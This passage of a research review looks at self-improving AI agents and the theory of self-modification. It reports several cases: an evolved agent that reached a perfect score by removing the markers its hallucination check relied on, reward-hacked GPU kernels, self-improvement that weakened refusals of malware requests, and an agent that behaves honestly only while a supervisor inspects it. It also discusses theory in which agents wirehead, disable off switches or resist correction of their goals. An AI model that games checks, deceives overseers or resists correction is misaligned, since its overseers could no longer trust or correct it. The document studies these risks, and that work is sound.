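Schmidhuber demonstrated his learner on toy problems, including a small maze. Ren and colleagues argue that early self-improving systems were hard to scale because they had to search huge numbers of low-level edits. A language model can instead propose edits in readable code, which leaves far fewer candidates to try. Current systems repeat a loop in which a model proposes a change to an agent's code, the changed agent runs on a set of tasks, a program scores the results, and a fixed rule determines whether to keep the change.

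Two such systems are the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE². *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the first to coding agents, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the second to agents that do machine-learning research. The table compares both systems with Schmidhuber's learner.

| System | What the designers fixed | What the system could change | What it kept |
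|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's learner | The set of instructions, the reward and the procedure for undoing edits | The probability of every instruction, including the editing ones | Edits followed by faster reward than the surviving edits before them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language models, the test tasks, the archive and the method of choosing parents | The agent's own code, including its tools, prompts and way of working | Every version that could still edit code |
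| AIDE² | The language models, the tasks, the budgets, the grading method and the agent that writes the changes | The research agent's code, including its search method and its use of memory | The version with the best hidden grade so far |

Hyperagents, another system from 2026, can change more of itself. According to Srikanth and colleagues, it can rewrite the routine that proposes its edits. One edit can therefore affect how it generates all later edits, as in Schmidhuber's learner.

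The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, a larger set. It enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

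After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate on the full test rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models did not change, so the gains came from the code around them. One agent gained a tool that replaced exact text in a file, where the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. Others made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose the best. The SWE-bench improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

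Two comparison runs suggest that self-editing and the archive both mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed. When the system kept no archive and always built on its latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a rule of keeping only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

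The original agent's code contained none of these new features, so they are unspecified behaviour. It is less clear that they were unanticipated, because programmers already used similar tools and methods. The designers would surely have wanted them.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to find an agent that no longer made up tool results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

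To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point for showing no sign of invented calls and, if it earned that point, could get a second for using tools every time it called the model.

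Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 through real improvements to its code. The edits in its lineage included an attempt to remove invented results from the model's text when no tool had run. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits in its lineage, without solving the problem, because it had stopped recording the markers that its instructions said not to change. The check then found no imitation, whether or not the model was still inventing tool calls.

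The edit may not have been a deliberate attempt to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which would be a reasonable way to tidy up a program in other circumstances. The effect on the score was the same either way. Because the system more often selects high-scoring agents as parents, it would also have tended to pass the fault on to later agents.

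### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

AIDE² has two agents. A research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. It gets a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution. A second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewritten research agent by running its submitted solutions on private data and averaging the scores. It accepts a rewrite only if this grade is the highest so far.

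In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues also graded a research agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years, and it scored 0.749. Two further runs also made progress, accepting two and four rewrites.

When a system keeps the best of many noisy results, luck alone can raise the score. The researchers therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The final agent beat the original on all four, and it matched or beat the company's agent. The largest gap was on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection, where the final agent's improvement over the starting program scored 0.793, compared with 0.262 for the original agent and 0.404 for the company's.

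The accepted rewrites changed how the research agent searched. The original always built on its highest-scoring attempt, while the final version kept several approaches going and periodically tried a different approach on its best solution. The final version also summarised earlier attempts instead of repeating them in full, which made its prompts much shorter. Some of the new code was useless. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but the researchers replayed it and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

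Calling this self-improvement is slightly misleading, because the company's own agent did all the rewriting in the main run and the agent being improved did not edit itself. The researchers later let an improved version do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, and compared it with the company's agent in three similar runs. The average final grade was 0.780 for the improved version and 0.782 for the company's agent, but there were too few runs to show that either is the better editor.

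The system also changed something its grade did not measure. Srikanth and colleagues asked several of the agents to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in neural networks. The selection process had never used this kind of task. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that trained real networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel had looked more than 2% faster on its own but then crashed or lost more than half of that speed-up.

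The original agent did this in 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program (55%), and the final agent in 12 (32%). The company's agent had a rate of 39%. But the definition does not distinguish a trick from a legitimate kernel that works badly in practice. The rate may therefore have fallen because the agent got better at writing kernels, because it cheated less, or both.

### How hidden scoring may explain the difference

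AIDE² may have reduced reward hacking because it used public scores to guide the research agent and private scores to decide which rewrites to keep. Suppose a rewrite makes the agent tailor its solutions more closely to the public score, raising its average public score from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowering its private score from 0.70 to 0.66. A loop that selected on public scores would accept this rewrite, but AIDE² would reject it. In practice, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² did not accept had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

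Over many rounds, this kind of selection should favour agents whose solutions also work on data they have not seen. The final agent's prompts for writing code all included a reminder that private data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. That would also help with kernels. By contrast, the search program in the compiler project described earlier selected versions mainly by visible tests and ended up with a table of stored answers.

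Hiding the score cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also hid their check for invented tool calls. Secrecy did help, since they report that cheating was more common when agents could see the check. But the check relied on markers recorded by the agent's own code, which the agent could change. In AIDE², the grade came from running the submitted solution on private data, so the agent could not improve it just by leaving something out of its records. A hidden check therefore seems to work better when the agent also cannot tamper with the evidence the check uses.

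Even AIDE² did not completely separate the agent's code from the process that graded it. The scoring program for one task had a fault that made every test case crash if any one failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. The repair was useful, but a different patch could have used the same access to raise the grade dishonestly.

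The two experiments differed in other ways, including their models and tasks. The check for invented tool calls may have been unusually easy to defeat, since an agent could pass it by removing evidence. A direct test of the explanation would be to run AIDE² twice, selecting on private scores in one run and public scores in the other, and compare the kernels that the final agents write.

### Self-improvement that weakened safety

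These loops selected agents for their performance on ordinary tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how such improvement affects an agent's safety. They call self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour "misevolution", and they looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

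For three of these, they counted how often an agent refused the same 160 requests to write malicious software.

| What changed | How it changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on problems it had set itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved lessons from earlier programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged an agent's steps to improve its coding | 36.3% | 5.6% |

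All three agents also became better at their ordinary work. The starting models and set-ups differed, so the table does not show which kind of change is most dangerous.

**Model.** The coding model in the first row used Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents programming problems and earns reward for solving them. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems or solutions, so the model had not learned to write malware from bad examples. Its safety score on HarmBench, a general test of harmful requests, also fell from 70.5% to 63.5%.

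To find out whether reward was responsible, the researchers trained the original model to imitate correct solutions from the same process. Its score on HarmBench fell further, to 52.25%. Imitating harmless examples can therefore cause this kind of decline without any reward. Other researchers had already shown that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

A second experiment used SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. After this training, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving tests to keep out automated programs.

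**Memory.** The second row of the table is the most surprising result, because the model's parameters did not change. The agent, which used the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and saved strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies into its prompt and asked it for malware. It refused about 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159, and its rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it did not refuse, but its code did not count as a successful attack.

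The comparison shows that the memories and the text around them together made the agent less safe, but not how much of the effect came from the memories themselves. Before the change, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards it also included instructions to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the task. Those instructions might weaken refusals even if the memories contained nothing useful. An experiment could test this by keeping the new instructions and replacing the memories with irrelevant text of the same length.

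Other evidence also suggests that the wording of the prompt matters. When Shao and colleagues added a warning that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the agent solved as many ordinary programming problems as before. In two other experiments, a different model refused 46.3% and 36.3% of the malware requests before any self-improvement, presumably because the set-ups differed. That 10-point gap arose without any memories, but it is much smaller than the 45-point fall.

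The researchers tested the effect of memory content more directly in 40 short scenarios about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote memories of past cases in which a bad action had usually earned better ratings than a good one. In the medical scenario, reassuring patients had worked better than sending them to hospital. When a user with a gunshot wound asked for help, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In one run of all 40 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. Without memories, none of the models behaved unsafely.

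That is a good control, and it shows that misleading memories can cause harmful behaviour. But because the researchers wrote the memories, it cannot show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself. They looked at this by simulating 100 conversations between a customer-service agent and its customers. The agent's behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth conversation and then suddenly got worse. Shortly before, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. That one decision was apparently enough to make it treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. However, the simulated feedback may have rewarded such decisions too much. One instruction the researchers published for a simulated customer was to give high scores only to a salesperson who lied.

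In the tool experiments, agents wrote a small program for one task and could reuse it for another. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack a compressed file and later use it on a file designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

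This result is weaker evidence about self-modification because it lacks a comparison with agents that did the second task without a saved tool. Those agents might have written equally insecure code from scratch. Reuse can still make a fault last longer, since an insecure tool stays available for later tasks.

Agents were also poor at checking tools from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69% when it was told to assess a project's safety first. The model could evidently detect much of the malicious code but usually did not check for it unless told to.

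In the last row of the table, the agent's workflow changed while the model's parameters again stayed the same. The original agent gave one answer to each request. A search program looked for a better arrangement of steps and selected one that generated three answers and used the model to choose between them. This raised the agent's score on ordinary programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malware requests it refused fell to 5.6%.

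Simple arithmetic may explain most of that fall. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A final step that always preferred working code to a refusal would then refuse at that same rate, which is close to the measured one. Answers to the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. But Shao and colleagues did find that the final step could favour a more detailed and more harmful answer. When they told it to avoid unsafe solutions, refusals rose only to 13.1%. Testing the model's answers one at a time could miss the problem completely, because the three-answer process could cause it without making any single answer less safe.

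## Would a reward-driven agent choose to change its own goals or policy?

In today's self-editing systems, a fixed rule written by people determines which edits to keep. A more capable agent might foresee what an edit would do and decide for itself whether to make it. For example, the robot vacuum could find the code that scores its work each evening and replace it with a line that always returns the maximum score.

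Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent system would normally refuse to change its goals, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. The argument assumes that the agent can predict what its successor would do and that it judges the result by its current goals.

### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. At every step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, that score is the latest reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its scores, with a score k steps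 ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later scores count for less.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a policy can already include a rule for responding differently after different experiences. The agent modifies itself only when it replaces that rule. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then.
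- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts its own actions as if the edit would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how the edit will change its actions.

In symbols, let u be the current utility function and u′ the next one, and let π be the current policy and π′ the next one. V is the expected total of later scores under the policy in its superscript. The value of an action is then the expected value of

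- u′ + γV^π for the hedonistic agent
- u + γV^π for the ignorant agent
- u + γV^π′ for the realistic agent.

Suppose the robot vacuum has two evenings left and does not discount future utility. Under its current utility function, an evening of vacuuming scores 0.6 and an evening in the dock scores 0. The robot vacuums on the first evening whether or not it also replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it does replace the function, nothing it does afterwards can affect its score, so suppose it spends the second evening in the dock.

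| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Keeps it |

Under the original utility function, the total is 0.6 if the agent replaces that function and 1.2 if it keeps it. Only the realistic agent gets both totals right.

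Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. No policy can beat the hedonistic agent's policy of always setting its utility to 1. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to submit a command that rewrites its utility function. After that, playing well no longer raises its utility. The program might act only to keep itself running at the maximum score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent has no incentive to rewrite its utility function, but it may ruin its own policy by accident because it assigns the same value to harmful and harmless edits.

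The proof for the realistic agent works forward one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal under the original utility function, and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent could take the same action in the world and keep its current policy instead. Because the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, the worse successor has a lower expected total utility, and an optimal agent will not choose it. Any successor it chooses must also act optimally, so the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice.

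The agent can still make useful edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations. The utility function does not need to penalise editing, which helps because designers would struggle to write a penalty that didn't also discourage useful edits. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem is more reassuring because it covers every optimal policy, and an agent might adopt any of them.

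### What goal preservation leaves open

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can rewrite their own programs and that value the future in a way equivalent to the realistic agent's. In a companion paper that year, they considered agents that can alter what they observe. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) report in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that Orseau and Ring concluded any reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to this "delusion box" problem. A realistic robot whose utility is the reading on its dust sensor would leave its utility function alone, but it might well tamper with the sensor. The theorem does not rule this out, because tampering would raise the robot's score under its current utility function.

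A realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the robot scores 1.0 points an evening by tipping over flowerpots, and its owner wants to change the utility function so that soil no longer counts. The robot predicts that it would then go back to vacuuming, which scores 0.6 under its current utility function. It would lose 4 points over ten evenings by that measure, so it has a reason to resist the change.

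Everitt and colleagues say that if designers intend an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent may turn that learning off. They say it may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the total utility it expects.

### Agents that are only nearly rational

The theorem requires an agent that always chooses the best available action, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected discounted utility. They prove that by step t, self-modification can cost such an agent as much as

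min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

in utility from that point on. The second term is the most that any agent could ever earn.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε may install a successor that behaves well at first and badly later. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10, and a tolerance of 0.1 is 1% of it. The possible loss reaches about 1 point after 22 steps and the full 10 after 44. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the possible loss takes about 460 steps to reach the maximum.

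Mistaken beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The errors do not compound because the agent keeps choosing successors that do very well by its slightly mistaken utility function.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline so fast. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. But the result shows that being nearly rational does not make an agent nearly safe from its own edits. By its own discounted measure, the agent never loses more than ε. The later decline matters to people who care about what the agent does in the long run, including many designers, who often adopt discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

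### Whisky and gold

The agents in these theorems know exactly what each edit will do, whereas a learning algorithm has to find out from experience, and algorithms differ in what they can learn from it. Leike and colleagues tested this with a small grid in which an agent walks to a pile of gold. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode, while each step subtracts 1 point. A flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

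Leike and colleagues compared two versions of an agent called Rainbow. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and both correct each estimate using the reward just received and an estimate for the next situation. They differ in which estimate they use for the next situation:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, as if the agent were about to act perfectly.
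- Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose, using invented step counts, that the route past the whisky takes 6 steps if the agent walks straight, the detour takes 8, and a drunk agent needs 40 on average. Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49 and the detour at 50 − 8 = 42, so it drinks. Sarsa learns that drinking brings 5 + 50 − 40 = 15, so it takes the detour. When the agents were trained, the Q-learning agent did drink the whisky, and it scored worse than the Sarsa agent, which avoided it.

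The Q-learning agent resembles the ignorant agent, since it values the future as if it would still control its own behaviour. A small technical setting can change this. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when Leike and colleagues let it learn from the rewards of three actual steps at a time.

They attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy they are following, whereas off-policy methods such as Q-learning learn about the best policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation was wrong. They built a version of Sarsa, called "virtual Sarsa", that samples the next action from the agent's policy but ignores any change the environment then makes to it. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores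 modifications just as Q-learning does. An algorithm's response to modifications depends on whether its update uses the action the policy would have chosen or the one that was carried out.

### An agent that behaves well only in simulation

Langlois and Everitt also designed a task with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and then either completes the task honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of episodes the agent goes to the place it did not choose, so it gains experience of both.

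Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages in the last column follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
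| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Working honestly in both places, with reality as the choice, would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that by deceiving the supervisor. This method tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, so it accounts for all of a policy's effects, including those on the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here, because their open failure reveals the flaw in the reward.

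Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on a modified whisky task and on another task from the earlier suite, and none was safe on both. In the second task, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button to disable the off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not press the button, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. An algorithm that responds to interference with its actions will avoid both damage and supervision, because it cannot distinguish between them.

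Designers can sometimes draw that distinction for it. If they record the move the drunk agent intended and treat its stumbling as part of the environment, Q-learning, too, learns to avoid the whisky. They can still leave the supervisor's interruptions out of what the algorithm learns. This works only when the interference depends on the action the agent chose in that situation, so it would not work for the supervisor with the simulation, who inspects what the policy would do elsewhere.

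Developers who train language models on reward mostly use policy gradients, which learn from the reward that actually followed the model's actions. In the original off-switch test, a policy-gradient agent called A2C learned to press the button. This was one small experiment, but it gives no reason to expect policy-gradient training to leave agents indifferent to interruption.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

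The example of the chess program that rewrites its utility function starts from the premise that the program wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent wants reward. Reward sets the size and direction of each training update, but the agent need not know that reward exists. A robot trained to collect dust might end up pursuing dust, clean floors, or the kitchen after dinner, without caring about the code that calculates its reward.

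Editing that code would bring in a great deal of reward, but if the robot has never edited it, no update has reinforced doing so. A robot that understood its training might avoid trying, because the reward would train it to care about the counter and neglect the dust. This is Omohundro's argument applied to a goal other than reward. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but later ran past it, which shows that training can instil something other than the rewarded goal.

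One reply is that some systems are designed to pursue reward, such as a program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues apply directly to such a program. Turner's point is about trained policies, whose goal is whatever the network happened to learn.

Another reply is that varied training may teach a policy to seek reward. An agent that works out what its grader rewards does well in every environment, whereas one that pursues a stand-in, such as running to the right, does badly wherever the stand-in doesn't lead to reward. Researchers measured growing sensitivity to graders during the training of OpenAI's o3, which suggests that training can have this effect to some degree, although responding to what a grader rewards is not the same as wanting to take over the grading.

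An agent can also behave as if it wanted reward without wanting anything. The policy that deceived the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's task only specified an action for each of a few situations, and it had no concept of reward or of a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless agree with part of Turner's conclusion, pointing out that many algorithms systematically fail to maximise reward when something interferes with the agent's actions.

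Turner's objection therefore shows that an agent trained by reward need not want reward, but it does not rule out that some agents will. Goal preservation also remains as much of a concern. If an agent learns a goal that nobody chose and can foresee the effects of further training, Omohundro's argument implies that it has a reason to protect that goal from correction. Designers would then face the same resistance as from a realistic agent, without knowing which goal the agent was defending.

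### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had argued over much of this on public mailing lists between December 2002 and June 2006. Hibbard wanted to build machines that learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward. He thought designers should make a machine safe through its values and leave its reasoning alone, except to make it accurate. Yudkowsky thought a machine also had to be able to reason about where its values came from and whether they were mistaken.

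Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, argued that a simple reinforcement learner would freeze its goals as soon as it could edit itself. It would judge every possible edit by its current goals. Since the part of the system that applies rewards exists to change those goals, the learner would judge that part to be purely harmful and remove it. Yudkowsky offered this as an objection to reinforcement learning, six years before Omohundro made the same argument.

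Hibbard (2002) replied that this tendency was an advantage. The machine would predict how each edit would affect its values and refuse any that would harm them, so it would keep serving human happiness. He admitted that nobody could prove its values would never drift, but argued that it would not choose to change them, just as a sane mother would not alter her brain to stop loving her children.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected the machine to protect its values, but they disagreed about what those values would be. Hibbard assumed it would value human happiness, which its rewards were measuring, while Yudkowsky assumed it would value whatever goals the rewards had produced so far. Turner's objection also depends on what the machine would value, and it favours Yudkowsky's assumption.

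Durant Schoon, who defended the Singularity Institute's (SIAI) approach, proposed that a machine should understand why its values are good, so that it could reconstruct them if somebody corrupted them. Hibbard, who had already published a *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that "values can only be derived from other values". A machine that compares two sets of values needs some standard for preferring one, and that standard is itself a value. Designers therefore have to supply the initial values, because reasoning cannot. Hibbard warned that if designers leave those values vague, powerful organisations will define them to suit themselves. He added in a later message (2003) that nobody could trace or predict a machine's detailed thoughts, but people could predict that it would try to satisfy its values.

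Yudkowsky (2003) conceded that his theory was incomplete and that he could not yet define its central terms. But he thought it would be a disaster to make any one generation's morality permanent. By the standards of his day the early twentieth century had been barbaric, and later generations would probably think the same of his own. He concluded that a machine needed people's ability to recognise moral failure and improve. He worried less about selfish designers than about well-meaning ones whose definitions did not do what they expected.

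Human happiness was his main example of such a definition. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that measured happiness by faces, voices and body language could satisfy the measure by drugging people or making vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The design would appear to work until the machine had the power to do this. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would model people's lives over the long term and learn that drugs do not make them happy. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

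Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to rule the galaxy could distinguish a human face from a tiny smiley. Yudkowsky (2006) agreed, but argued that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them as the designers would. Suppose the training examples of happiness are all human smiles, and the counterexamples are dogs, cats, boats and cars. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples perfectly, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. A machine that later encounters smiley faces can see every detail of them, but those details do not determine which rule it should have learned. More intelligence does not help, because the missing information concerns what the designers meant.

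Hibbard (2006) answered that people mostly agree about how to classify things, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify them the same way. This is a fair reply, and modern language models do learn a great deal about what people mean by ordinary words, but a machine could also measure agreement wrongly. Yudkowsky had already suggested that tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy such a machine. The CoinRun experiment later produced a small version of the problem, because two goals fitted its training levels equally well.

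Hibbard's later work moved some way towards the objections. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considered a machine that learns from people's evaluations and might raise its score by changing the people. One remedy was to judge each decision by people's values at a single moment, and to update that moment as time passes. Hibbard noticed that the machine might then remove the updating, since its current values gave it no reason to keep it. This is very close to the objection Yudkowsky had raised in 2002. Hibbard instead chose to give no value to any action that raises people's evaluations by altering their values. He doubted that anyone could prove this would always work, and suggested estimating the probability that it would.

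## Can designers predict what a learning agent will do before they train it?

Hibbard expected people to be able to predict a machine's aims, though not its detailed thoughts. Before training an agent, designers may want to predict the score it will reach (how much dust the robot vacuum will collect), the kind of behaviour that will earn that score (whether it will get the dust from floors or flowerpots), or the action it will take in a particular situation (which way it will turn at the leg of the table). Scores are usually the easiest to predict and single actions the hardest. Most questions about safety concern the kind of behaviour, which is between the two in difficulty.

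### Predicting the win but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety. To write the story, an author would have to think of whatever the character thinks of.

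Chess programs raise the same difficulty. The programmers of IBM's Deep Blue could not predict each of its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it chose its moves, so they could expect it to steer towards winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* makes the general point that an agent's designers must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will choose. An agent that designs its own successor is in the same position. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how such an agent could reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than itself, in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015).

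Knowing an agent's goal is different from knowing how likely each of its next moves is. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If you are playing Deep Blue and it makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and your chances are worse than you thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. This difference disappears in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

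In chess, the program's score and the programmers' purpose are the same. When the score is only a proxy for that purpose, the same reasoning predicts only that the score will rise and that an unexpected action will probably help raise it. Anyone could have correctly predicted that the CoastRunners agent would collect more and more points, but that prediction didn't show whether the boat would race.

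*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the problem by splitting a learned reward into two parts,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some other feature that happened to earn reward, and α is the weight on the real quality. Suppose α is 0.7. An answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.69, while a worse answer with q = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.72. Designers can be confident that training will raise r and still not know which part will do the rising.

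### What a clean test rules out

Designers can also test the agent and count its failures. A behaviour with probability p needs about 3/p independent trials to have a 95% chance of appearing, so N trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A failure rate at that bound would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

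Designers would need about three billion trials without a failure to establish a bound of less than one expected failure in a billion uses. Even then, the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that only counts failures can miss large differences in risk, because two queries that both got a safe answer may not have been equally likely to get a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. One can estimate it by asking the same question many times. If the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, one can instead calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives each word.

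The forecast uses the most dangerous queries in the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

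A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds.

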